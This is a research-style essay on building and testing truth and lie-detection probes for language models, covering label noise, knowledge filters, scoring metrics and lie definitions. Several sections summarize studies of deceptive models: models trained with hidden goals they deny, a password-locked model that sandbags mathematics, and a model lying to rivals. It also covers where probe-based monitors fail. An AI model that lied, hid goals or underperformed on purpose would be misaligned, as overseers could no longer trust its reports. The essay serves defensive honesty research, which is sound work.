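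No published study appears to have done this with truth probes. Gekhman and colleagues mention the effect of the training set as possible future work. Servedio and colleagues came closest, but their two training sets differed in more than the filter. So the case for filtering rests on derivations and on experiments that tested a slightly different question.

### Training on easy questions, testing on hard ones

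A probe builder who keeps only known facts will mostly keep easy ones. Studies of easy-to-hard generalization bear on whether this matters. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) trained language models on easy questions and tested them on hard ones. They used four question sets, ranging from third-grade science to college-level mathematics and science, and defined difficulty in seven ways, including school grade, expert rating and the number of reasoning steps.

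One of their methods was a linear probe. For each question, they put every answer option after the question, took the activations at the final token, and counted the option with the highest probe score as the answer. The probes trained on 160 questions, whether easy or hard, so that neither kind had more data. They compared the results with prompting the model with no examples at all:

supervision gap recovered = (easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised)

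All three terms are accuracies on hard test questions. If the unaided model gets 50%, training on hard questions gives 60%, and training on easy questions gives 58%, then training on easy questions recovers 80% of the gap.

With Llama-2-70b, the share of the gap recovered was between 70% and 100% on all the human measures of difficulty. This is the main result, and it comes from in-context learning with eight or ten solved examples in the prompt. Hase and colleagues report that the finding is robust across their other methods, including linear probes. Recovery fell as the difference in difficulty grew. On college questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples 57%. Because the measure is a ratio, it doesn't show the size of the gap, and a recovery of 100% means little if hard training data adds only two points.

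Hase and colleagues suggest that a few easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has, and that this works much the same way at any difficulty. If so, a probe trained only on known facts should lose little accuracy on harder ones. But a model may know the answers to questions that people find hard. Accuracy fell as questions got harder, so the models presumably knew fewer of the hard answers, but Hase and colleagues didn't sort the questions by what the model knew. They also couldn't rule out that test questions had appeared in the models' training data, which would mean the models already knew the answers to some of the hard questions.

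A further experiment, which used linear probes on high-school and college questions, bears more directly on noise from unknown facts. Hard data was assumed to have twice the labeling error rate of easy data. Once the rates reached 10% for easy and 20% for hard, training on easy data gave better accuracy on hard questions. By the earlier formula for evenly guessed facts, those rates correspond to known shares of 0.8 and 0.6. The correspondence is loose, because a wrong answer key differs from a right answer the model never learned. Still, the result suggests that moderate differences in label noise can outweigh the benefit of training on the kind of question the probe will face. When hard questions were instead assumed to cost twice as much to label as easy ones, easy data was also the better purchase more often than not.

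Studies disagree about how general this is. Hase and colleagues cite earlier work in which BERT, a much older and smaller model, did worse on commonsense reasoning after training on easy examples. They attribute the difference to newer models learning more before finetuning. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) lists later studies that found better generalization and consistency from hard data, and criticizes most of this research for splitting questions only into "easy" and "hard". It measures difficulty from the model's own behavior instead of human ratings, which is much closer to measuring what the model knows.

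### Moving probes from simple facts to harder sets

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* trains truth probes for Llama-3.1-8B on simple statements about topics such as cities, inventors and chemical symbols, labeled true or false according to the facts. It tests them on 50 MMLU questions from each of 57 subjects, with one right and one wrong answer to each question. It also trains probes on 70% of the MMLU questions and tests them on the rest. The probes trained on simple statements generally had the higher AUROC.

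One would expect this result if unknown facts in MMLU had spoiled the labels for the probes trained on it, but the result doesn't prove that they did. The training set is varied, with 57 subjects and a few dozen questions in each, and its answer format differs from that of the simple statements. Either difference could also have affected the result, and the paper includes no check of which answers the model knew.

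In the same paper, a transferred probe still performed weakly on TriviaQA. Of the answers the model sampled, 55.29% were correct. Together with the acceptance figures given earlier, this implies that the probe accepted about 93% of the correct answers and about 65% of the wrong ones. It therefore classified about 67% of the answers correctly, compared with 55% if it had accepted them all.

A probe can do worse than that on new data. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

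| Method | Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Average accuracy on eight other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression probe | 82.28% | 54.44% |
| Difference-in-means probe | 77.08% | 50.71% |
| Finetuning the whole model | 79.50% | 56.51% |
| Asking the model | 62.96% | 63.31% |

The better probe outperformed asking the model directly by 19 points on the probe's training dataset, but did 9 points worse on other datasets. Training on more than 40 datasets raised accuracy on unfamiliar tasks to about 70%. The variety of the data mattered much more than the amount, since an average of ten examples per dataset was enough to do well.

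If the variety of examples matters more than their number, losing some to a knowledge filter does little harm, unless the filter removes whole topics. Filtering the pooled data could do that by keeping many facts about capital cities and none about record labels. It is safer to filter within each topic and then draw equal numbers from each.

A probe's performance can drop on harder material for reasons other than missing knowledge. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* shows this with factual tasks that all use the locations of the same cities. The simple tasks use statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and their negations, while a hard one might claim that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. In the later layers of Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on the simple statements transferred well to negated and combined ones, but their performance fell sharply on counting.

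Training on a somewhat harder task didn't help much. A probe trained on counts over two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on counts over five, while a probe trained on the five-city task itself reached 0.82. So the activations carried information about whether the five-city statements were true, but not along the direction the two-city probe had learned. The five-city statements are also longer, which the paper acknowledges could contribute to the two-city probe's low score.

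When a test set is split into known and unknown facts, "known" has to refer to the statement being scored. A model may know where all five cities are and still be unable to judge whether a count of them is correct. If the filter checks only the model's knowledge of single cities, counting statements that the model can't judge end up in the known part. They lower its score and make the probe look worse at reading beliefs than it is.

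### Scores within one question and across a dataset

Accuracy can be split into known and unknown parts, but AUROC can't, because it compares every true statement with every false one, including pairs in which only one statement is known. With *s* = 0.7 for both classes, 49% of pairs contain two known statements, 9% contain two unknown ones, and 42% contain one of each.

Mixed pairs can have a large effect on AUROC. Suppose a probe separates known statements perfectly but can't tell true from false among unknown ones. If the unknown statements score above every known false statement and below every known true one, the probe ranks all the mixed pairs correctly and its AUROC is 0.91 + 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.955. If the model instead rejects whatever it doesn't recognize, so that unknown statements score like known false ones, the AUROC is 0.85. Accuracy is 85% in both cases, given a suitable threshold.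 A high AUROC on a mixed dataset is therefore weak evidence about how the probe treats unknown facts.

A related problem affects test sets made from a model's own answers. A probe may have a respectable AUROC over the whole dataset even if it cannot choose between two answers to the same question. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne et al., 2025) trained linear probes on activations taken after the model had read a question but before it had produced any of the answer. These probes predicted whether the answer would be right in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, and they generalized from trivia to other sets of factual questions but struggled with mathematical reasoning. Such a probe would give every answer to a question the same score, because its input does not include the answer.

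Scoring within each question removes this advantage. Gekhman and colleagues use a pairwise measure, K, which resembles AUROC when averaged over questions but compares only answers to the same question. They argue that a probe may reject a wrong answer because the model is uncertain, whereas correctly ranking all the candidates for one question is much more likely to require knowing the fact.

A probe can also rank the answers to each question perfectly but score lower when answers to different questions are compared. Suppose it gives the right and wrong answers to one question 0.9 and 0.8, and those to another question 0.3 and 0.2. The right answer scores higher within each question, but one of the four comparisons between a right and a wrong answer fails (0.3 against 0.8), so the AUROC is 0.75. In a real example, the Volvo B58 question, the probe's K was 1 but its top answer scored only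 0.465, so a threshold of 0.5 would have marked all six answers wrong.

Which score to use depends on what the probe is for. A system that warns a user about a single answer needs a threshold that works across questions, so accuracy or AUROC over the dataset is appropriate. For choosing among several sampled answers, or for showing that a model knows something, the score within questions is appropriate. That score can only be computed for questions with at least one right and one wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues dropped about 8% of their questions because every sampled answer was correct, and those are presumably among the questions the models knew best.

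### What to publish with a probe

A reader can work out what a probe is good for if the report on it contains these figures:

- the share known *s* in the test set, with the number of facts and statements in each part, and the size of any group that fits neither
- the knowledge filter, and whether it also shaped the training set
- the probe's accuracy on known facts, on unknown facts and on all facts, with confidence intervals computed over facts, since the true and false statements about one fact aren't independent
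- the accuracy of asking the model on each of the same parts, with a note if the filter used the same question
- the accuracy of a classifier that sees only the words
- AUROC over the whole dataset and the score within questions, if the test set has several answers per question

Here is how the accuracies might look for an invented test set of 2,000 statements.

| | Known (1,400) | Unknown (600) | All (2,000) |
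|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on all facts | 92% | 70% | 85.4% |
| Probe trained on known facts | 95% | 55% | 83.0% |
| Asking the model | 97% | 48% | 82.3% |
| Classifier that sees only the words | 69% | 68% | 68.7% |

The probe trained on all facts scores best of the four in the last column, but in the unknown column the classifier that sees only words does nearly as well. The probe's lead therefore probably comes from a pattern in how the builder wrote the statements, and it would disappear on statements written another way.

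## Checking what the model knew when the probe is meant to catch lies

Anyone building a probe to catch lies has to check what the model knows. Labels based only on whether a statement is true mark both lies and honest mistakes as false, so a probe trained on them treats honest mistakes as lies.

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that the model generating it believes to be false, whether or not the model intends to mislead anyone. A model that says the capital of France is Toronto when a user asks for a wrong answer is lying, but one that says so consistently in many different contexts is making a genuine error. The paper uses this definition because it covers the false statements that someone could in principle detect with access to the model alone.

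They also count a statement as a lie if the model generally knows the truth but is confused at that moment. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) use a stricter definition in *Did you lie?*, under which the model must know it is lying in the context where it lies. This definition suits a probe better, because a probe can only detect what the activations contain when the model makes the statement.

### Asking before applying pressure

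The MASK benchmark takes the model's answer to a neutral question as its belief, whether or not that answer is correct.

Several newer datasets also require the neutral answer to be correct. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play 15 characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther and an astronomer who puts the Earth at the center of the universe. They define a model's *default belief* as what it consistently says as a plain helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. To check this belief, they told the model only that it was a helpful assistant and sampled five answers to each question at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. They dropped any question whose answers disagreed with the facts.

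For one of their datasets, Cooney and colleagues kept only the trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Each question then appears twice, first with a system prompt that encourages honesty and again with a system prompt that induces a lie.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) applies the same idea to customer service. The model receives a company's policy and a customer's record, then answers a neutral question, such as whether the customer is entitled to a refund to the original payment method. Only the cases it gets right count when it later talks to the customer under pressure to save the company money. The facts are in the prompt, so the question tests whether the model understood them, not whether it learned them in training. A correct answer also doesn't show that the model knows the truth about other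 claims it might make, such as an invented fee or deadline, so a knowledge check has to cover the same claim that the builder later labels as a lie.

### How many mistakes get through

Asking a question once, neutrally, is a weak check of what the model knows if it often guesses. Suppose it knows the answers to 700 of 1,000 yes/no questions and guesses evenly on the other 300. Under pressure, it lies on 10% of the questions it knows and keeps guessing on those 300.

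| Rule for labeling an answer a lie | Real lies | Guesses labeled lies | Share of "lies" that are guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| False under pressure | 70 | 150 | 68% |
| Also right when asked neutrally once | 70 | 75 | 52% |
| Also right in all of five neutral answers | 70 | about 5 | 6% |

More than half the "lies" found with a single neutral question are guesses that were right the first time and wrong the second. This share falls when the model lies more often. If it lied about half of what it knows, guesses would make up 18% of the "lies" in the second row. For two of their test settings, Wang and colleagues sampled 20 neutral answers and required at least 75% to be correct. A model guessing between two answers with equal probability would pass about 2% of the time. All these figures assume that guesses are independent, which is false when the model habitually guesses the same answer.

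This kind of error occurred in Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They collected about 200,000 labeled examples from eight model families, using 12 methods of eliciting lies. In one of these methods, the user hints at a preferred answer. The hint sometimes changed the model's answer at random, toward or away from the user's preference, but they first labeled every change toward that preference as sycophancy.

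Answers that go from wrong to right under pressure to lie show roughly how much of the shifting is random. In the example above, the model would go from right to wrong on 75 unknown questions and from wrong to right on another 75. A builder who sees many answers improve under pressure should distrust the apparent lies too. If pressure also pushes the model's guesses toward the false answer, counting the improved answers underestimates how many apparent lies are only guesses.

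### What a second look changes

Hopkins and colleagues gave GPT-5 their candidate lies and the ground truth, and asked it to remove borderline cases. About 25% of the labels changed. For tests of whether a model judges a message differently when it is presented as the model's own, 46% of the labels were unstable. The changes were concentrated in these tests and in ordinary sycophancy, so the 25% figure probably overstates the problem for lies about plain facts.

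It isn't an error rate either, because the judge also makes mistakes. In samples of ten examples per category, GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on all ten sycophancy cases, eight of the factual cases taken from MASK and seven of the cases where a model misdescribed its own reasoning. Hopkins and colleagues write that they find it hard to trust even their best labels.

Mistakes in the answer key also produce wrong labels. Cooney and colleagues audited a published set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics, in which a model counts as lying if it answers correctly when the question looks innocent and wrongly when the user seems to intend harm. They had a model without refusal training check the key for the answers from Llama 3.3 70B. The checking model disagreed with 13% of the labels on honest samples and 34% on supposed lies. Answers may shift with the wording more often when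 the key is wrong or ambiguous, which would explain why such questions are more common among the supposed lies.

How many questions a belief check removes depends mostly on how hard the questions are. von Klinski and colleagues don't report how many theirs removed. A separate step, human review and balancing of the "yes" and "no" answers, reduced their set from 1,630 to 1,486 questions (9% fewer). Few questions like "Does the Earth travel around the Sun once each year?" should fail a belief check. On harder material, a check as strict as the six-attempt test in *HACK* would remove about a third of TriviaQA and two thirds of Natural Questions.

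### Lies about the model itself

Some of the lies that matter most for safety are about the model itself, such as denying that it has a hidden goal. No reference source lists a model's goals, and asking the model neutrally doesn't settle what they are, because a model can be wrong about itself.

Cooney and colleagues tested this by asking Llama 3.3 70B, as released, about hidden goals and behaviors it had not been trained to have. It confessed on 4 of 22 questions in the first set (18%), on 3 of 11 in the second (27%), and on 17.5% to 20% of questions for each of four behaviors in the third. In the third set, two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models falsely confessed on at most one question in 40 per behavior. The first two sets are small, and one confession is debatable. Llama agreed that it aims for whatever behavior reward models rate highly. This may be partly true, since reward models are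 programs that score answers during training.

A neutral check would record each false confession as the model's belief. If the model later denied having a hidden goal, the dataset would label that true statement a lie. Many of the models that researchers have trained to deceive, so they can test lie detectors on them, start from Llama 3.3 70B.

Such test models may also lack the beliefs they are supposed to be lying about. A model trained to say that the sky is green might still believe it is blue, might have come to believe it is green, or might have learned the sentence as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available test models and found limited evidence that most held the intended beliefs. Some developers had checked only that the models showed the trained behavior.

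Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 test models from the two Qwen models, covering seven hidden behaviors. In one, the model assumes the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. The test models reason in text before they answer, and Cooney and colleagues kept only the responses in which that reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. Training had also shaped the reasoning, so it could be a learned output too. They therefore also tested whether the belief affected tasks outside the training data, such as translating "I was very pleased" into French, where the adjective depends on the speaker's gender. The gender models built from the older Qwen version acted on the belief in 60% of such cases, and those built from the newer version did so in 78%. A model trained to underperform in mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems.

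Probes did poorly on these better-verified lies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.5. The median balanced accuracy of a probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on the better-verified ones. For a probe that reads the model's answer to "did you lie?", the median fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

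### When the model is confidently wrong

Most of these checks discard questions on which the model holds a false belief, but those are the only questions where labeling by fact and labeling by belief give different labels. Here are the possibilities for the Eiffel Tower, which opened in 1889.

| The model believes | The model says | Label by fact | Lie if believed false | Lie if false and believed false |
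|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 1889 | true | no | no |
| 1889 | 1905 | false | yes | yes |
| 1905 | 1905 | false | no | no |
| 1905 | 1889 | true | yes | no |

The fourth column follows Wang and colleagues. The fifth follows Hopkins and colleagues and the definition Cooney and colleagues start from. Both of these also require the statement to be false. The two columns differ only in the last row, where a model denies its own false belief and so happens to say something true.

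The third row causes the most labeling errors if answers are labeled by whether they are true. Suppose the model is confident about 800 questions, is wrong about 100 of them, and lies about 10% of both groups. Labeling every false answer as a lie gives 70 lies and 90 sincere mistakes, so 56% of the positive examples are wrong. It also puts the ten lies from the last row among the honest examples. By Wang and colleagues' definition, there are 80 lies. The rarer lying is, the larger the share of positive examples that are sincere mistakes.

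Those 90 answers agree with what the model has learned, so a probe trained to flag them as lies has no conflict to detect. It might instead fit the labels by learning which subjects the model tends to get wrong. It would then raise false alarms about honest answers on those subjects.

Hopkins and colleagues give their judge unclear instructions for this case. They tell it to count an answer as a lie if it conflicts with the task's ground truth, but also tell it that honest mistakes are not lies. A judge needs to see the model's neutral answer to tell a lie from an honest mistake.

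von Klinski and colleagues drop questions the assistant gets wrong because they want to test whether detectors can recover knowledge the model demonstrably has. That is reasonable for training, but in the remaining data, every false answer is a lie and every true one is honest. High accuracy therefore can't show whether a probe detects conflict with the facts or conflict with the model's belief.

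It seems best to leave confident false beliefs out of the training set but keep them for testing. The procedure for filtering facts already finds candidates, because it marks questions that the model answers with the same wrong answer each time. Some of those answers will be habitual guesses, so their labels will be less reliable than those for known facts. Confident false beliefs may not be rare, since 11% of Llama-3-8B's answers in the experiment by Cheang and colleagues were associated hallucinations, and some of those may be such beliefs.

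Examples for the last row are harder to collect because the prompts in these datasets normally press the model toward falsehoods. A dataset builder would need a prompt that presses the model to say 1889 when it believes 1905. Only someone auditing the model's honesty has a reason to count the result as a lie.

### Whether behavior can show belief

If a model gives the right year when asked in several wordings, and a wrong one only when a prompt rewards it, the wrong answer probably doesn't come from ignorance. Cooney and colleagues warn that different beliefs can produce identical behavior, so no set of answers proves what a model believes, but this matters little in practice for simple facts.

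The worry is more serious for trained behavior. Wang and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to solve mathematics problems like a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They acknowledge that the model might believe the wrong answers it gives without the password. But when they quoted its solutions back to it, still without the password, it could tell which contained falsehoods with an AUROC of 0.87. When they had it write the user's next message, it admitted the error after 77% of its wrong solutions, but it also called 40% of its correct ones wrong. They call their evidence significant but not definitive, and the 40% false-positive rate is a good reason for caution.

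Verification is also circular, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it states is a form of lie detection. A verified dataset therefore contains only lies that some method can already detect, and it favors detectors that resemble the method used to verify the lies. For example, a judge that read the models' reasoning scored 0.82 on Cooney and colleagues' test models, far above the probes, but the researchers had selected those lies by reading the reasoning.

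Neutral questions probably cause a similar bias. Wang and colleagues included MASK expecting it to be easy, because a model can flag its own false statements when asked about them separately. This simple method reached an AUROC of 0.95. MASK's lies are ones the model contradicts when it isn't under pressure, so asking again is bound to work well. A probe that scores below this baseline on MASK might still do better on lies that the model maintains in every context.

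### Beliefs that depend on the role

A model's beliefs may also change with the role it plays. Hopkins and colleagues suggest this could happen with one of their prompts, which makes the model a media specialist for a drug company that recalled a painkiller over possible contamination but wants to talk about a packaging defect. If it does, the model's answer to a neutral prompt is the wrong standard for judging whether it lied in the role, and a detector trained on labels based on that answer would learn to spot the change of role.

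They add that this would explain why detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play. That failure is weak evidence for their explanation, though, because detectors also failed to transfer between kinds of lies that involve no role-play.

von Klinski and colleagues' reply is to measure every answer against the default assistant. An answer that contradicts the assistant's default belief is a lie even if the character would sincerely agree with it. They give a safety reason, which is that the user reads the same falsehood whatever is going on inside the model. This settles how to label the data without settling what the model believes while playing a role. It suits a monitor that protects users, but a probe trained on these labels would also flag an actor for saying his lines.

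Their results suggest that the model's default belief can still be read during role-play. They placed the assistant's truthful answer and the character's false one after the same character prompt, so the label could not be inferred from the prompt. A probe trained on simple facts, including examples where the prompt called for the wrong answer, separated the two with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.99 in the three models. Three of the nine other probes they tested on Llama 3.3 70B fell below 0.5, apparently because they partly track whichever answer the prompt calls for. The probe trained on simple facts was weakest on fictional worlds, with an AUROC of 0.69 for a Harry Potter wizard in Gemma 3 27B.

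Von Klinski and colleagues dropped every question the assistant got wrong, so the probe may be detecting well-known truths rather than what the assistant believes.

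## Testing whether the probe follows the world, the belief or the output

When a model knows a fact and has no reason to lie about it, labels based on the world, the model's belief and its output all agree. A knowledge filter that works well leaves only such facts. On the filtered dataset, a probe trained on whether statements are true therefore ends up with the same weights as one trained on what the model will answer. Testing on held-out facts from the same dataset can't distinguish the two either.

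Training a probe on every labeled fact includes statements on which the world and the model's belief differ, but it doesn't teach the probe to follow the world, because the activations don't contain facts the model never learned. To find out what a probe follows, its builder has to find or create cases in which labels based on the world, the belief and the output differ, then check which labels the probe's scores match.

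### Facts implanted by training

Testing whether a probe follows the world or the model's belief requires a model that confidently believes something false. *Believe It or Not* compares three ways of making one. The researchers wrote 24 false facts, each with several paragraphs describing a world where it is true, and tried to instill them in Llama 3.3 70B one at a time. One method put the fact in the system prompt. Another edited the weights directly, for example to replace 350°F with 450°F as the temperature for baking a cake. The third, synthetic document finetuning, trained the model on 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and similar documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

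They trained an ordinary truth probe by logistic regression on the final token's activations at layer 35 of the edited model, using 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. They then tested the probe on both answers to a question about the implanted fact. They counted a success only if it classified the implanted answer as true and the original answer as false. Random guessing would succeed a quarter of the time.

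Prompting and document finetuning both had high success rates, except on claims that contradict basic science or history, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. So a probe trained on world labels can follow an implanted belief rather than the world, as a belief probe should.

However, prompted models often gave up the false fact when told to answer from first principles or when a second model argued with them, while models finetuned on documents mostly kept it. The probe scored both kinds of model as believing the false fact, so its score may partly reflect what the current text presents as true. The probes also favored the false facts considerably before any were implanted, so only the change from the original model counts as evidence.

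A stricter experiment tested whether any linear probe could expose the implanted facts. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts that were not implanted. They trained probes on 59 of the 60 topics and tested them on the one left out. The probes caught most of the false facts but missed every false event dated after the model's training data ended and three of the five dated before. The researchers caution that the difference the probes found may not be disbelief, since the generated documents contain unusually many words expressing surprise. For the same reason, a builder should keep implanted facts out of a probe's training set, because the probe could learn to recognize traces of implanting.

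The way researchers implant a fact also affects whether belief and output agree. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, finetuned Qwen3.6-27B on false outcomes of 12 recent events, using two sets of training answers for each. One set came from a prompt instructing the model to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. The other came from a prompt describing a coherent world in which the outcome had happened. They removed the prompts before training. To measure what remained of the original belief, they used a truth probe:

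surviving belief = (mean score of true statements − mean score of false statements) / spread of scores on unrelated text

Every model trained on the instructed answers asserted the false outcome on new questions, but in some of them the probe still ranked the true outcome higher. With the coherent story, the probe came to rank the false outcome higher in most models. A probe that followed the output would have done so in every model.

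Models with more surviving belief also gave more harmful answers to unrelated questions. For the instructed set, the correlation was 0.96 after excluding one outlier, a fact about Pluto. This is a strong correlation across about a dozen facts, but facts that are hard to overwrite may differ from the others in ways other than belief.

In a separate experiment from the same study, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that two measures of belief can disagree. They finetuned models on increasingly wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. Afterward, the probe was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, but the models still assigned higher probability to the right answers on multiple-choice questions. Anyone who implants facts to test a probe should therefore use another method to confirm that the model believes them.

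Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, offer one such check that needs no statements labeled true or false. Their "Jacobian lens" uses a fitted linear map to translate a middle layer's activations into words, and they count how often words like "false" and "incorrect" appear in the lens's output while the model answers. The count was high when the original Qwen3-8B dealt with a false fact from its prompt. A version finetuned on documents about one false fact had a low count for that fact and a high one for other falsehoods. The check assumes that disbelief shows up as such words, so a low count is weaker evidence of belief than a high count is of disbelief.

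### Mistakes the model makes on its own

A model's belief and output can also disagree without finetuning. For *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) collected wrong answers that the model contradicted when asked verification questions, so the stored knowledge was correct and the output was not. For example, a model may answer "Hillary Clinton" when asked for a politician born in New York City, yet give a different birthplace when asked where she was born.

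In one study, researchers trained linear probes with world labels on 2,400 answers, half of them correct, to questions from three quiz datasets, then applied the probes to the model's own answers. The scores were poor at predicting whether an answer was correct but much better at predicting whether the model would later retract it, which it seldom did. Llama 3.1 8B retracted 26% of its wrong answers on one dataset and 15% on another, and two other models retracted fewer.

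Yang and Jia conclude that the probe reads a momentary belief that can differ from stored knowledge. To test this, they added or subtracted the difference-in-means direction at the answer's last token. Pushing toward "incorrect" made the models retract over 70% of all answers, right or wrong, and pushing toward "correct" nearly eliminated retraction. These results would also fit a direction that represents how firmly the model will stand by its answer, which is closer to output than to belief.

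Either way, the experiment shows that a knowledge filter can test a fact in a different context from the one the probe reads. A filter based on the verification questions would mark the model as knowing Clinton's birthplace, but the activations after "Hillary Clinton" look like those of a correct answer.

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, sorted responses by whether they were correct and by whether the model itself judged them correct. Where the two disagreed and the model was confident, directions learned from correctness labels often ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. Lu also estimated separate directions for correctness and self-judgment. In all four models tested, the self-judgment direction transferred above chance between mathematics and factual recall, both ways, while the correctness direction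 scored below chance in every one of these tests. This is somewhat encouraging for reading a model's beliefs, but a probe meant to catch errors would miss the ones the model is most confident about.

### Models that answer falsely in some contexts

A model can know the correct answer and still give a wrong one. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) finetuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to follow a specific wrong rule when "Bob" appeared. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, such as 12 + 34 = 56. They produced 96 of these models, one for each combination of 12 tasks and eight base models.

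The probes were trained only on prompts with Alice and tested on prompts with Bob. On questions where the two characters disagree, an AUROC of 1 means the probe follows the correct answer, and 0 means it follows the output. Probes on middle layers usually followed the correct answer, but probes on later layers sometimes followed the output.

They measured how much of the gap between a performance floor and ceiling the transferred probe recovered, as Hase and colleagues did for easy and hard questions. The floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's contexts, and the ceiling from a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap. When the training questions were also easier than the test questions, it recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79 against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

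The task about capitals was a poor test because its floor (0.89) and ceiling (0.93) were so close. This was apparently because the models had trouble learning Bob's rule, which is to call a city a capital if it is the largest in its region, and a disagreement test needs a wrong answer that the model reliably gives.

Mallen and colleagues also propose a way to choose a layer without any dishonest examples. The builder measures each layer's AUROC on ordinary validation data and picks the earliest layer whose margin above 0.5 is at least 95% of the best layer's margin. If the best layer scores 0.90, the builder picks the earliest layer that scores at least 0.88.

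They noticed that a probe trained on Alice's prompts could be learning either the correct answer or the answer the model will give. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls complete agreement between two such labels *perfect aliasing* and studies its consequences in a small game. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report it correctly to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. It answers with a letter, and the code linking letters to bits changes on every trial, so a probe can't succeed by detecting the letter.

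With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are identical, so a probe trained on either has the same weights. With rivals, one is the opposite of the other. Reversing the labels turns an AUROC into one minus itself, which gives an exact identity for any probe trained only on allies and tested on rivals:

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

A reward-trained Gemma-2-9B lied to rivals on every trial tested. The probe trained on allies had an AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rivals at the last layer. It was ranking the rival trials almost perfectly in reverse, so the low score does not show that the model had hidden or lost the truth. When Jayabahu trained the probe on allies and rivals together, still with the true bit as the label, the AUROC was 1.000.

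Jayabahu acknowledges a flaw in the comparison. The mixed probe had about 700 examples and the ally-only probe about 350, and they were not tested at equal size. The bit also appears in the prompt, so the mixed probe might be reading a copy of it. Simple copying is less likely given the results of a version where the model has to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. There, a mixed probe on a Gemma model instructed to lie stayed at chance through layer 16 and then reached 1.000.

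A probe trained on examples where the truth and output labels are identical doesn't necessarily follow the output. In two of the trained models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, the ally-only probe scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. Validation on honest examples can't show whether a probe will follow the truth or the output. Jayabahu compared two probes on one prompt given to Llama-3.1-8B, one trained on that prompt and the other on a different prompt. Both classified the held-out ally trials perfectly, but on the same rival trials they scored 0.080 and 0.986 for truth, respectively.

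### How many lies the training set needs

A short derivation, with the same kind of simplified clouds as before, shows why a few dishonest examples may not be enough. Suppose truth moves the activations along *d*, and the answer the model will give moves them along *o*, perpendicular to *d*. In honest contexts, a true statement is at +*d*/2 + *o*/2 and a false one is at the opposite point. In lying contexts, the output part reverses, so a true statement is at +*d*/2 − *o*/2.

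If a share *p* of the training examples come from lying contexts, with true and false statements balanced in each, the difference between the class averages is

*d* + (1 − 2*p*) · *o*

With *p* = 0, the probe points along *d* + *o*, an equal mixture. On new lying examples, the gap between its average scores for true and false statements is

|*d*|² − (1 − 2*p*) · |*o*|²

If this is negative, the probe ranks lies above truths. Suppose *o* is twice as long as *d*, which might be the case near the output. The probe then ranks lies above truths until 37.5% of the training examples come from lying contexts, and it points exactly along *d* only at 50%. If *o* is half as long as *d*, the probe ranks lying examples correctly even with none in training. This would explain why middle layers work better, if the output direction grows stronger in later layers.

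Logistic regression should need fewer lies, because it gives more weight to examples it gets wrong. The derivation also assumes that all lies look alike. The sharp drop from prompted lies to better-verified ones in Cooney and colleagues' tests suggests that examples of one kind of lie may not remove the output component that matters for another.

### Knowledge that the answers don't show

Belief and output can also differ when the model fails to produce what it has learned. Gekhman and colleagues measured this with K, the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which the right answer scores higher. They compared their probe with scores that use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating the answer, with or without an adjustment for length, and the probability of "True" when the model judges a proposed answer.

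The probe's average lead of 40% over the best output-based score is relative, so if that score ranked 50% of pairs correctly, the probe would rank 70% correctly. The lead was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. Llama judges proposed answers well, and the probe's lead over Llama's other output-based scores is considerably larger.

In the extreme cases, which made up 9% of the questions, the probe's top-ranked answer was correct but the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The share was 7.2% when Gekhman and colleagues also required the model's probability of generating the correct answer to be under 1%.

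A filter based on the model's answers discards these facts and every other case in which the model holds the right answer but gives a wrong one. Those cases are the reason to use a probe instead of asking the model.

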